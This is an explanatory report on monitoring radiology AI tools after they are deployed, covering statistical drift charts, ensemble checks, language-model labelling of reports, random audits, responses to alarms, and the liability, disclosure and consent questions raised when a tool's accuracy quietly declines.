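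*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a service that looks for unusual individual scans. The researchers, some of whom work for the company whose platform the service runs on, tested it at two NHS trusts. They ran stored chest X-rays, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other, through two commercial AI tools as if the tools were in daily use. Each trust processed its own X-rays and shared only summary figures.

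At the first site, the software flagged 78 X-rays as outliers. This count is a poor measure of image quality there because the researchers set the cut-off slightly above the 90th percentile of the same X-rays' scores, so just under a tenth would have been outliers however good they were. The paper states that 90 percent of the outliers had real quality problems, mostly poor positioning, but it gives causes for only 66 of the 78 (85 percent) and doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't report how many of the other 820 X-rays had similar problems, so it isn't clear that the software was finding the worst images.

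### Counting positive results

The share of scans a tool marks as positive is known as soon as the tool has run, but it varies by chance from week to week. To tell a lasting change from a few odd days, FAMOS uses a risk-adjusted cumulative sum chart, which keeps a running score for each finding.

For each patient, a formula estimates p, the probability that the tool will give a positive result if it is behaving as it did before. In FAMOS, p depends on the patient's age and sex, so that a run of elderly patients doesn't look like a fault. The hospital also chooses R, the size of change it wants to detect, as a multiple of the odds of a positive result. The score S starts at zero, and each scan updates it:

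S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + W(t))

where W = ln(R / (1 − p + Rp)) after a positive result and W = ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp)) after a negative one.

Suppose p is 0.10 and R is 2. The normal odds of a positive result are 1 to 9, and doubling them gives 2 to 9, or a probability of 18.2 percent. A positive result is then 1.82 times as likely as before, and W is the logarithm of 1.82, or +0.598. A negative result is 0.91 times as likely as before, and W is −0.095. One positive result therefore raises the score by about as much as six negative results lower it. While the tool is stable, nine results in ten are negative and the score keeps falling back to zero. It can't go below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't delay the next alarm. If the odds double, the score rises by about 0.03 per scan on average.

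Somebody investigates when the score reaches a limit. These are approximate averages for the example above, with three possible limits.

| Alarm limit | Scans between false alarms | Scans needed to detect a doubling of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 | 75 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 105 |
| 5 | 6,800 | 135 |

Raising the limit from 3 to 5 makes false alarms more than eight times rarer and delays detection by only about 60 scans. At 100 scans a day, a chart with a limit of 5 would give a false alarm roughly every ten weeks. Changes take much longer to detect when the finding is rare. If the tool normally marks 1 percent of scans as positive, a chart with a limit of 4 needs about 850 scans to detect a doubling of that rate.

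A chart like this would have worked well in the Scottish breast-screening service, where the tool's recall rate roughly tripled after software upgrades to the X-ray machines. If the rate on an upgraded machine went from 10 to 30 percent, a chart with a limit of 4 would usually have triggered an alarm within about 40 mammograms.

A chart of the share of scans flagged would be much less useful if the tool began to miss disease. In the invented head-CT example, the tool flags 140 of 1,000 scans, 45 with bleeds and 95 normal. If its sensitivity fell from 90 to 70 percent, it would flag 35 bleeds and the same 95 normal scans, 130 in total. Missed bleeds would triple from 5 to 15, but the share of scans flagged would fall only from 14 to 13 percent. A chart designed to detect a halving of the odds would not signal so small a change.

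In FAMOS, the output charts were stable for most findings but gave four signals. One tool reported diffuse opacities in the lungs more often than expected and two abnormalities of the aorta less often. The other reported masses in the centre of the chest more often than expected. The researchers had set each limit by simulation so that a stable tool would have about a 5 percent chance of crossing it during the study. They ran separate charts for each tool, finding and direction of change, and didn't correct for the number of charts. With 20 findings per tool (an invented figure), there would be 80 charts and about four false alarms, as many as the signals in the study. The researchers accept that some of the signals may be due to chance.

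These input and output results come from the first site only, because the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days and the researchers didn't extract the second site's data in time.

### Second opinions from other models

A count of positive results doesn't show which ones are wrong. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to find bleeds on head CTs and used them to check a commercial tool. If all five agree with the tool, the radiologist can be more confident in its answer. If most of them disagree, the radiologist should set the answer aside and read the scan as usual. The method checks each scan as it arrives and doesn't need access to the commercial tool's internal workings.

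The tool was wrong on 592 of 2,919 scans. At least one of the five models disagreed with it on 454 of these, but on the other 138 all five made the same mistake. Most of the 138 showed either a very faint bleed or something that looked just like one, so the extra models failed on the scans where a radiologist would most want help. All five models agreed with the tool on 1,617 scans in total, and about one in 12 of these shared answers was wrong. (A hospital with a different mix of patients would get a different figure.)

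The warnings were also less useful for scans that the tool had cleared. When 30 percent of patients had bleeds, acting on the warnings improved accuracy by 3.4 percent, and 1.1 percent of scans had a false warning. When 5 percent had bleeds, accuracy improved by 0.41 percent, and 1.4 percent of scans had a false warning. Training the extra models also takes a lot of data. Fang and colleagues used up to 18,370 scans and found that the benefit of adding more began to level off at about 10,000, which is more than many small hospitals could label.

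### Whether readers agree more over time

Hospitals can also record how often readers accept a tool's results. In FAMOS, four readers at each site reviewed 18 chest X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. They saw the tool's findings and either accepted all of them or rejected the output. At the first site, where experienced radiographers had time set aside for the reviews, agreement didn't change significantly. At the second, senior trainees fitted the reviews around their clinical work, and agreement rose by 0.074 log-odds per session (P = .020), which corresponds to a rise from about 70 percent to about 83 percent over the ten sessions.

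However, no reader crossed the control limit on their own chart. One of the four readers at the second site moved steadily towards the upper limit, another moved downwards, and the other two showed no lasting trend. With so few readers, one person could account for much of the overall rise.

The trainees' growing trust may have been justified, as may the rising approval of AI results on the PACS-AI platform, but the study had no reference standard to test this. Every X-ray already had a radiology report, which the readers couldn't see. Comparing the AI results they accepted with those reports would have shown, at least roughly, whether they were accepting more wrong ones.

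A fall in agreement is also ambiguous, but it is easier to investigate because someone can recheck each scan that produced a disagreement. When agreement rises, the scans that need checking are ones that nobody questioned.

### Language models that read the reports

Comparing a tool's results with radiology reports by hand takes too long for more than a small sample, so several groups have used language models instead. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) used nine language models to check a commercial bleed-detection tool on 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals. Each language model classified the report's conclusion by whether it described a new bleed.

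Two radiologists then read 1,726 of the reports, most of which they had chosen because the tool and the language models disagreed. In 236 reports (14 percent), they couldn't tell whether the patient had a new bleed, for example because the report said only that nothing had changed. Among the rest, one of the best language models correctly classified 85 percent of the reports that described a bleed and 72 percent of those that didn't. It would probably do better on ordinary reports. A frequent mistake was counting scalp swelling as a bleed inside the skull.

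The tool's measured performance also depended on which language models read the reports. For the same tool and patients, agreement with the reports was 0.52 when GPT-4o read them alone and 0.57 when all nine models voted, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A hospital that changes its language model might therefore see the score rise or fall when the tool's performance hasn't changed. The study also didn't count the scans on which the tool failed to run.

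Flanders and colleagues describe a larger study by Rohren's team, covering 332,809 head CTs, in which a single language model did much better. According to *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection*, an article on the trade site HealthManagement, the model's accuracy was 99.5 percent. Its one error was a bleed the radiologist had mentioned outside the report's conclusion. But the team checked only 200 scans, all of which the tool had flagged, so the result doesn't show how well this method would find bleeds the tool missed.

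*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) warns that a language model's mistakes in reading reports can distort the measured accuracy of the AI tool, and the effect can be large when a disease is rare. Suppose 100 of 2,000 patients have a bleed, the tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent, and the language model misreads 5 percent of reports at random. The language model correctly labels 95 of the bleeds, but it also labels 95 of the 1,900 normal scans as bleeds. Of these 190 scans, the tool flags about 86 of the real bleeds and 9 or 10 of the normal scans, for a total of 95. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 50 percent, although its true sensitivity is 90 percent.

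One precaution is to let the language model label a report as unclear. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026), a study of tools that detect blood clots in the lungs, included an "indeterminate" label and checked the language model on 200 reports that doctors had labelled. A hospital could also have a person read the reports for which the language model's uncertainty is high. In *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, Aguirre-Chavez and Sankaran (2026) found that a language model's uncertainty helped identify mistakes in extracting information from heart CT reports, but not scan results that a later, more invasive test of the arteries contradicted.

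Reading the reports more accurately therefore doesn't reveal when the reports are wrong. The radiologists in the study by Flanders and colleagues could see the tool's results while they dictated, so they may sometimes have agreed with the tool because they followed it.

### Confirmed diagnoses and random audits

Finding what the tool and the reader both missed requires evidence from outside the report. Confirmed diagnoses are the best evidence, but they arrive late and mostly concern patients who were already suspected of being ill.

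Confirmed diagnoses are scarce, so Dolin and colleagues propose statistical tests designed to use as few as possible. A hospital first sets τ, the largest loss of accuracy it can tolerate, and then tests whether M₀ − M₁ > τ, where M₀ is the tool's accuracy before installation and M₁ is its accuracy now. This avoids alarms about trivial differences. A related test covers which patients the tool gets wrong, as well as how many. If a tool was wrong on 10 percent of patients both before and after a change, but nearly all the later errors came from one scanner, this test could detect the difference even though the average was the same.

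The hospital can reduce the number of scans it needs to label by choosing the most informative ones to check, such as those on which several models disagree. The source for this approach is a position paper, so it doesn't show how well the approach works in a hospital. It lists the shortage of labels and the detection of gradual decline in a tool's performance as open problems.

Checking only the doubtful scans would also miss the errors that no model flags. Suppose that a tool and its readers have cleared 10,000 scans, 50 of which show disease, and that a second model flags 500 of them, including 35 of the 50. Rereading those 500 would be well worth the work, since it could find up to 35 missed patients. But the hospital would learn nothing about the other 9,500 scans, which include the remaining 15 missed patients, unless it also reread a random sample of them.

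In a random blinded audit, a radiologist rereads a random sample of cleared scans without seeing the tool's output or the original report. If n scans contain no misses, the highest plausible miss rate m, with 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean result only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly m = 3 / n

If an audit of 300 scans finds no misses, the miss rate among cleared scans is therefore probably no higher than 1 percent. To lower that limit to 0.1 percent, the radiologist needs about 3,000 scans with no misses. In the example above, finding no misses in a sample of 300 would mean that the 9,500 undisputed scans contained at most about 95 misses. With the 35 from the disputed scans, the total would be between 35 and about 130.

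A limit of 1 percent may be adequate for bleeds in an emergency department, but it is nearly worthless in screening. If 6 women in every 1,000 have cancer, a programme that found no cancers would have a miss rate of only 0.6 percent. About one in six audits of 300 mammograms would contain no cancers, and the programme would pass those audits. If an audit of 3,000 mammograms finds no misses, the limit of 0.1 percent means at most about one missed cancer per 1,000 women, so the programme must be finding at least five of the six.

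The calculation assumes that auditors find every case of missed disease. If they find only 80 percent, a clean audit of 300 scans gives a limit of 1.25 percent instead of 1 percent. Auditors may also lose concentration if they expect nearly every scan to be normal, so the hospital should mix in some scans with known disease, which would also show how much each auditor misses.

At five minutes a scan, reviewing 300 scans takes 25 hours and reviewing 3,000 takes 250. A hospital could spread the larger audit over a year, but by then the tool or the scanners may have changed. It could also share the work with other hospitals that use the same version, perhaps through a registry such as Assess-AI, as long as each also checked its own results.

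### The Mayo Clinic's programme

The Mayo Clinic's 17 in-house AI tools together run more than 10,000 times a week. Before 2024, according to Cook and colleagues, radiologists were often the ones who noticed missing results, and their reports had to wait. The clinic then set up a programme with daily, weekly and yearly checks.

Every day, software emails IT staff about technical failures or high memory use, and users can report errors through a ticket system. Every week, the team checks the number of runs, the failures, the scan settings and the patients against earlier values, and gets an alert when something new appears, such as an unfamiliar scanner model. Once a year, the team reviews each tool in detail and asks its users whether they still need it.

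Besides the brain MRI tool that had stopped running, the team used the weekly counts to detect a problem with a tool that outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. A change in the hospital's computer systems had cut off its supply of scans. The team learned that a different model already did the same job, and retired the tool instead of repairing it.

A tool that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing, and in the daily reports each failure looked like a separate problem. In the yearly review, the team analysed the failures together and found that most involved a new type of CT scanner that can produce larger images with thinner slices. The tool sometimes ran for over an hour on one of these images before failing. Specialists then had to draw the outline from scratch, and the median turnaround was 44 minutes instead of 19. The team stopped sending images above a certain size to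 the tool and began developing a new model.

This is a good record, but all of these faults were in routing, use or computing, and none was a loss of accuracy in a tool that still appeared to work. That may be partly because many of the tools outline organs, and specialists or radiologists review the outlines before anyone uses them. For three of the tools, the clinic keeps the corrected outlines and can measure how much people had to change. A tool that clears chest X-rays produces no outline to correct, so a hospital that copied the Mayo programme for such a tool would still need a random audit.

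### Acting on an alarm

FAMOS didn't test how to respond to an alarm, and Merkow and colleagues leave the response to each hospital. Who to alert depends on the signal. IT staff can deal with a tool that has stopped running. A change in the scans should be reported to the radiographers and physicists, who are likely to know about a new scanner or setting. An alarm that suggests a loss of accuracy should go to a named radiologist with the authority to switch the tool off, or to a deputy on nights and holidays. The readers on duty also need to know when a tool is off or unreliable.

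A hospital could use two limits on the same chart. With the figures in the table above, reaching 3 might prompt a check of recent scans and of the list of changes to scanners and software. Reaching 5 might take the tool off display until that check is complete. A stable tool would reach 3 about every 800 scans and 5 about every 6,800, so the hospital would seldom withdraw a tool that was working. Charts are too slow for some faults. If two patients return with obvious disease that the tool missed on scans from the same scanner, the radiologist should be able to stop the tool that day.

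A hospital often doesn't need to stop a tool everywhere. The Mayo team withheld only the images that its artery tool couldn't process, and a hospital with a fault on one scanner could withhold only that scanner's images. Some tools are also much easier to switch off than others. Without a triage tool, radiologists go back to reading scans in the usual order. But if a tool has replaced one of two readers in a screening programme, somebody has to read those mammograms, and the hospital should know who that would be before it starts using the tool.

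After a repair, the monitor needs a new reference period. Merkow and colleagues recalibrated theirs to data from late 2020, and its readings returned to the normal range. They recommend recalibrating only after an audit. Otherwise the monitor would treat the faulty period as normal, and the alarm would stop while the fault continued.

The hospital must then decide which earlier patients to check. It needs to know when the fault began, which scanners and software versions it affected, and which patients the tool cleared in that time. If nobody knows when the fault began, the hospital has to search back to the last check that the tool passed. If it tests the tool yearly rather than weekly, it may have to search through a year of scans instead of a week's.

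Suppose a fault on one scanner affected 2,000 chest CTs, 100 of which showed a lung nodule that needed follow-up, and lowered the tool's sensitivity from 90 to 60 percent. The tool would miss 40 nodules. If radiologists accepted the tool's result in half of those cases and missed 10 percent of the rest, 22 patients would go home with an unreported nodule. If the tool had been working normally, five or six would have.

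These patients are among about 1,730 whom both the tool and the radiologist cleared. A radiologist can reread the stored scans, and the hospital then needs to contact only the patients with a nodule. A quicker option is to run the repaired tool on the old scans and reread only those it now flags. This would find 16 or 17 of the 22 if the repaired tool detects 90 percent of all the nodules, including those it found before. The other five or six would remain undetected, so a full reread is better if the hospital can manage it. If the fault was in the software that produces the image, rereading may not help, and some patients may need another scan.

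All of this requires the hospital to keep a record of which version of the tool processed each scan and what result it gave. The FAMOS platform kept its raw data for 30 days, which would be far too short. A screening programme has to keep its records at least until the next round, when some of the missed cancers are found.

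## Responsibility, consent and scans that no radiologist reads

When a hospital discovers that an AI tool has been missing disease, patients will want to know who was responsible. The radiologist who signed the report is the easiest person to identify, but may have had no way to know that the tool had got worse.

### Whether the radiologist is to blame

People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person could have foreseen and prevented it. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a 2025 review, describes responsibility for malpractice in much the same way. By this test, a radiologist isn't to blame for missing a lesion that reconstruction software erased before the image reached the screen, or for failing to notice a decline in an AI tool's performance that shows only across many patients.

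Responsibility is harder to judge when a radiologist misses a visible bleed after a tool's false all-clear. Malpractice law generally requires radiologists to use the care, skill and knowledge that their peers ordinarily use. In the British mammography experiment on automation bias, experienced readers missed about twice as many of the cancers the tool overlooked when they used it as when they read alone. A radiologist who misses such a cancer has done worse than most working alone, but no worse than most using the same tool.

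The second comparison seems fairer if the hospital requires radiologists to use the tool and sets their pace of work. But that comparison could leave an injured patient with no claim against the radiologist, so it matters whether anyone else is responsible for those working conditions.

### A tool that gets worse after a scanner upgrade

In the first section's example, a software upgrade to one CT scanner lowers a bleed-detection tool's sensitivity on that scanner's images from 90 to 60 percent. The tool then misses four of ten patients with bleeds instead of one, which is too few for any of the five radiologists to notice a pattern.

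The main argument for holding the radiologist responsible is that they can see the scan and make the final decision. They might also take less care if somebody else always paid for their mistakes. The law has tended to agree. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review from 2025, notes that traditional doctrine places liability on clinicians, and *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on Britain and Ireland, describes courts as reluctant to hold developers liable. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a heart-screening tool. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. (The same article quotes a professor who says that American courts are now finding AI companies responsible for what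 their systems do.)

In the scanner example, suing the radiologists would not fix the fault. The threat of a lawsuit may make a radiologist look harder at a scan, but it can't help them compare results across scanners if they never see those results.

The hospital is in a better position to do that. It knew the date of the upgrade and could have sorted the tool's results by scanner. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring, because many systems are a "black box", which makes their flaws hard to identify. That is a weak excuse here, since a hospital can count a model's misses on each scanner without understanding how the model works.

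A rough test on 40 patients with bleeds would almost certainly reveal a fall in sensitivity to 60 percent. But if 5 percent of the people scanned have bleeds, the hospital would have to scan about 800 people on the upgraded scanner to find those 40, so it can't be blamed for not knowing the new sensitivity in the first week. It could still have warned its radiologists that nobody had tested the tool on the upgraded scanner, or hidden the tool's output for that scanner until somebody had. A radiologist who relied on the tool despite such a warning would bear more of the blame.

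The developer knows which scanners and software versions it tested and can compare results from many hospitals. In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, adopted a policy on who should be liable when a defective AI product harms a patient. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable instead of the doctor. The tool in the example may not be defective, because it worked well until the hospital changed the scanner. If the developer's instructions ruled out the new scanner software, the hospital ignored them. But the developer deserves much of the blame if it had seen the same drop at another hospital and told nobody.

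Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, describes a more useful test, which the AMA published in October 2026 for AI that performs clinical functions. It assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Applied to the example, it gives roughly this result:

| | What they controlled | What they could have known | What they could have done |
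|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | The report | That this scan showed a bleed | Search the scan as if there were no tool |
| Hospital | The upgrade and the use of the tool | The date of the upgrade and, later, the results for each scanner | Warn readers, hide the output, test the tool |
| AI developer | The model and its instructions | Which scanners it had tested, and any failures elsewhere | Limit the tool's use, warn customers |
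| Scanner manufacturer | The content of the upgrade | How the images would change | Tell hospitals before installation |

The hospital bears most of the responsibility in this version of the example because it knew about both the upgrade and the tool. The developer may not have known about the upgrade, and the scanner manufacturer may not have known about the tool.

An indemnification clause in a contract can make a hospital pay for claims against the vendor, which gives the vendor less reason to look for faults. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's proposals target these clauses and divide responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in the outcome. Radiologists are divided. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 review, cites a European Society of Radiology survey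 in which 41 percent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's harm, and another 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### Proving what caused the harm

A patient who sues usually has to prove that somebody's carelessness caused the injury. In the scanner example, the tool misses four bleeds in ten, and it would have missed one of those four before the upgrade. The chance that the upgrade caused any particular miss is therefore three in four. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so each patient could meet the standard on this point. (They would also have to show that the radiologist would have reported the bleed if the tool had flagged it.)

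If sensitivity had fallen only to 82 percent, the tool would miss 18 bleeds in every 100 instead of 10, and the chance that the upgrade caused any particular miss would be 8 in 18, or 44 percent. Every patient would lose on this point, even though the upgrade had caused nearly half of the misses. A compensation fund that didn't require proof of fault would help these patients, but something else would have to make hospitals and developers carry out their checks.

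### What mock jurors decided

In March 2026, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published a study in *Nature Health* on how people judge a radiologist who overrules an AI tool. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor wanted to give t-PA, a drug that can worsen a brain bleed, and ordered a CT first. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

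Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it. The others read that the radiologist had looked twice, before and after seeing the AI's result. In the first group, 106 of 142 participants (nearly 75 percent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) in the second, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). The difference is 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the first group was almost 50 percent more likely to side with the patient, but these counts give 41 percent.

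AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. This doesn't fit the scenario, in which the radiologist rejected the AI's warning both times. Participants may instead have thought that one look wasn't enough to justify overruling the AI, but the study didn't investigate their reasons.

The second reading didn't help the patient in the story, because the radiologist still missed the bleed. A hospital that adopted double reading because of this study would have better evidence that the practice protects radiologists from blame than that it prevents missed bleeds.

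In November 2026, Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported on an earlier study by the same group, which had appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 people judged a missed brain bleed and a missed lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had worked without AI, and others read about an AI tool that had either found the abnormality or missed it. Bettelheim and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) give these results for the brain bleed:

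| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50% |
| The AI also found nothing, and participants knew how often its all-clears were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 73% |

For the missed lung cancer, 79 percent of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. Participants were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had overruled the AI when they were told its error rate.

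After the scanner upgrade, the tool and the radiologist both miss the bleed, as in the middle two rows of the table. The tool's failure wouldn't have hurt the radiologist's defence and might have helped it, although the gap between 56 and 50 percent could be due to chance. The jurors might also hear an outdated error rate if nobody had tested the tool since the upgrade. In the head-CT example from the first section, 5 of the tool's 860 all-clears are wrong, or 0.6 percent. At a sensitivity of 60 percent, 20 of 875 would be wrong, or 2.3 percent, which is about four times the earlier rate.

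Both studies used short written scenarios instead of a trial, so the percentages don't predict how often real patients would win in court. According to AJMC, nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also missed the abnormality.

Doctors may judge one another in a similar way. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked American and German adults and German doctors to judge a case in which a cancer patient was harmed by chemotherapy. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. On a seven-point scale, Americans gave accepting it an average rating of 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74, while German doctors gave 6.03 and 5.31. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts,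 so replacing a jury with experts might not remove the penalty for rejecting AI advice. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting it received similar ratings. The case didn't involve imaging, and the 248 doctors in the analysis came from only four academic hospitals.

### How fear of liability affects readings

In the head-CT example, the tool raises 140 alarms for every 1,000 patients, and 95 of them are false. A radiologist gets no legal benefit from correctly dismissing a false alarm, but wrongly dismissing a true one leaves a record that the patient's lawyer can show to a jury. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Grayson Baird, one of the mock-jury researchers, told Penn State. Recommending another scan is safer for the radiologist, but if every radiologist did this for every alarm, 95 healthy people in every 1,000 would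 have an unnecessary test.

*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast radiologists in which this fear affected more than 52 percent and was the third most common source of stress. Some doctors may respond by using AI less. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article on cancer care, says that doctors without clear legal protection prefer to use AI to confirm their work, which gives up part of its benefit.

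The mock-jury studies don't suggest any similar pressure to question a tool's all-clear. Jurors judged radiologists who agreed with a mistaken all-clear no more harshly than radiologists who had no AI. Fear of liability may therefore lead radiologists to follow up more false alarms without helping the patients whose disease the tool misses.

The AMA wants laws to protect doctors who decline to follow an AI recommendation. Such laws would reduce the pressure to follow false alarms, but a law that protected every refusal would also protect a radiologist who dismissed an alarm without looking. A law could avoid this by protecting only those who had looked at the flagged area and recorded why they disagreed, although writing the reason takes time.

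### What to tell patients, and what they can refuse

Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reports a Pew Research Center poll in which 72 percent of US adults said it was extremely or very important for their provider to tell them when AI is used in their care. According to CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*, 46 percent didn't know whether their care had ever involved AI. Gleeson (2026), in *53% of US adults feel they have no say*, adds that a majority felt they had little or no control over its use.

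A notice that a hospital uses AI can mislead patients. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) describes a November 2026 poll of 5,330 adults, in which 53 percent were comfortable with AI reviewing their images if a doctor could override it, but only 13 percent if no doctor was involved. Many people evidently expect the doctor to catch the AI's mistakes. A hospital that tells patients only that a radiologist checks every result encourages more confidence than the evidence on automation bias supports. It should also tell them that the radiologist and the AI together can miss disease, and explain how to ask for another opinion.

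Whether a patient can refuse AI depends on what the tool does. A hospital can easily switch off a second-opinion tool for one patient. Exempting a patient from a tool that sorts the worklist is harder, because moving other patients up the list moves that patient down. Refusing AI reconstruction may mean a longer MRI scan or a higher CT radiation dose. In a screening programme where AI has replaced one of two readers, a woman who refuses it needs a second radiologist. If 5 percent of 20,000 women screened each year refused, the programme would need 1,000 extra readings, and it could offer this choice only if it still had enough radiologists to do them.

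### Disclosure after a fault

In the previous section's example of a fault on one scanner, 22 of about 1,730 cleared patients had an unreported lung nodule. The hospital must tell those 22 promptly so that they can get follow-up. It should also tell them that a faulty tool contributed. Each report has a radiologist's name on it, so a patient who hears only that somebody missed a nodule will probably blame the radiologist.

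The hospital's duty to the other 1,700 or so patients is less clear. If a radiologist has reread their scans and found nothing, individual letters would worry many people for little benefit, and a public notice might be enough. If the hospital can't reread the scans, or the fault damaged the images themselves, these patients need to know, because some may want a new scan.

The hospital also has a reason not to tell patients about a fault, because each patient it tells may sue. It would be better to agree on the rules for disclosure before any fault occurs, and to let someone who doesn't manage the hospital's legal costs decide whether to tell patients.

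### Reusing patients' scans

Developers need old scans to train and test their tools. SimonMed (2026), a US imaging company, says it used more than 150,000 of its patients' examinations to adapt a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. The company didn't say in its announcement whether the patients knew. The Mosaic test of report-drafting models also reused 237,905 earlier examinations.

A hospital can't check an AI tool for faults without looking at its patients' results. These checks protect the same group of patients, and they would be less reliable if many opted out. Training a commercial product with their data mainly benefits the company and its future customers, so there is a stronger case for asking permission, or at least for letting patients refuse.

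Removing names doesn't guarantee privacy. A scan of a very rare condition may identify the patient, and models can predict characteristics such as race from the image alone. Removing age, sex and scanner type from the records would protect privacy a little more, but would prevent the hospital from finding faults that affect one group or one machine. Deleting records early causes a similar problem, because the hospital may need them to trace patients after a fault. Restricting who can see the records seems better than deleting information needed for safety checks.

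### What imaging professionals told researchers in Vienna

In *Ethical AI*, Stogiannos, Georgiadou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 43 people at the 2024 European Congress of Radiology about ethical problems with AI in imaging. Thirty-five were radiographers and only four were radiologists. Thirty-one had used AI tools. Most worked in Europe, and the interviews averaged about 15 minutes.

The researchers grouped the concerns into four themes and counted how often each came up.

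| Theme | Mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 42 | Privacy, consent, selling data to companies |
| AI and society | 31 | Relying too much on AI, unclear accountability, lack of governance |
| AI performance | 23 | Unnoticed failures, bias, disagreement between AI and people |
| Patient care and safety | 14 | Loss of personal care, lack of trust, compromised safety |

These are counts of remarks, so they don't show how many interviewees shared a concern. The interviewers specifically asked about data privacy, consent, governance and bias, which may be why data protection came first. The study included too few radiologists to show much about how the people who sign reports see their own responsibility.

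The remarks do show that people who work with these tools recognise some of the problems described above. One interviewee said that professionals who see the AI's answer first are more likely to be biased by it. Another pointed out that some algorithms learn from well-positioned X-rays, which staff can't always produce in everyday practice. Interviewees suggested remedies including continuous monitoring, stricter regulation, better education and tools that explain their results. Explanations may help less than they hope, because heat maps have a mixed record of helping radiologists reject wrong advice.

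### Chest X-rays cleared by AI

When AI reads scans autonomously, no radiologist sees them, so the question of how much to blame the radiologist doesn't arise. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) examines whether British hospitals could let AI issue reports on normal chest X-rays while radiologists read the rest. British law currently requires a human to sign every report.

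One argument for letting AI read scans without a radiologist is that patients wait too long for reports. Nash and colleagues put Britain's shortage of radiologists at 30 percent and estimate that 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. They cite a 2015 workforce census for these figures, so the numbers are uncertain. If an X-ray shows early lung cancer, a month's wait delays treatment however good the radiologist is. Software can produce a result within minutes at any hour.

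Radiologists also make mistakes. *Deep Learning System Boosts Radiologist Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* cites estimates that 3 to 5 percent of radiologists' readings contain errors or discrepancies. Rejecting an autonomous tool for missing some disease would be unfair if the alternative misses more.

According to Nash and colleagues, developers can set a tool to a sensitivity above 99 percent, but its specificity is then only 28 to 67 percent. Suppose 400 of 1,000 chest X-rays are abnormal and the tool detects 99 percent of them. It would clear 172 X-rays at the lower specificity and 406 at the higher, including four abnormal ones in either case. Radiologists would have 17 to 41 percent fewer X-rays to read. They would also see at least 198 normal X-rays that the tool had labeled abnormal, and these labels might lead to unnecessary tests.

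Results like these depend on what counts as normal, and studies have used different definitions. An X-ray that is unremarkable in an elderly patient with chronic lung disease might be worrying in a young adult. Even when an X-ray is correctly classified as normal, the patient may need further tests. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan. A radiologist could recommend one after reading the patient's history in the request, which a tool given only the image would lack.

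Removing the radiologist matters most if the tool gets worse. Suppose that, when radiologists do review the results, they follow the tool in half of its misses and overlook 10 percent of the rest, as in the earlier calculation. For every 1,000 patients with disease, the numbers missed would be:

| The tool's sensitivity | A radiologist also reads the scan | Nobody else reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 or 6 | 10 |
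| 90%, after a scanner upgrade | 55 | 100 |

When the tool's sensitivity is 99 percent, the radiologist's review saves four or five patients in 1,000. When sensitivity falls to 90 percent, the review saves 45. A trial run while the tool is working well could therefore make the review look unnecessary, even though it would save about ten times as many patients after a fault.

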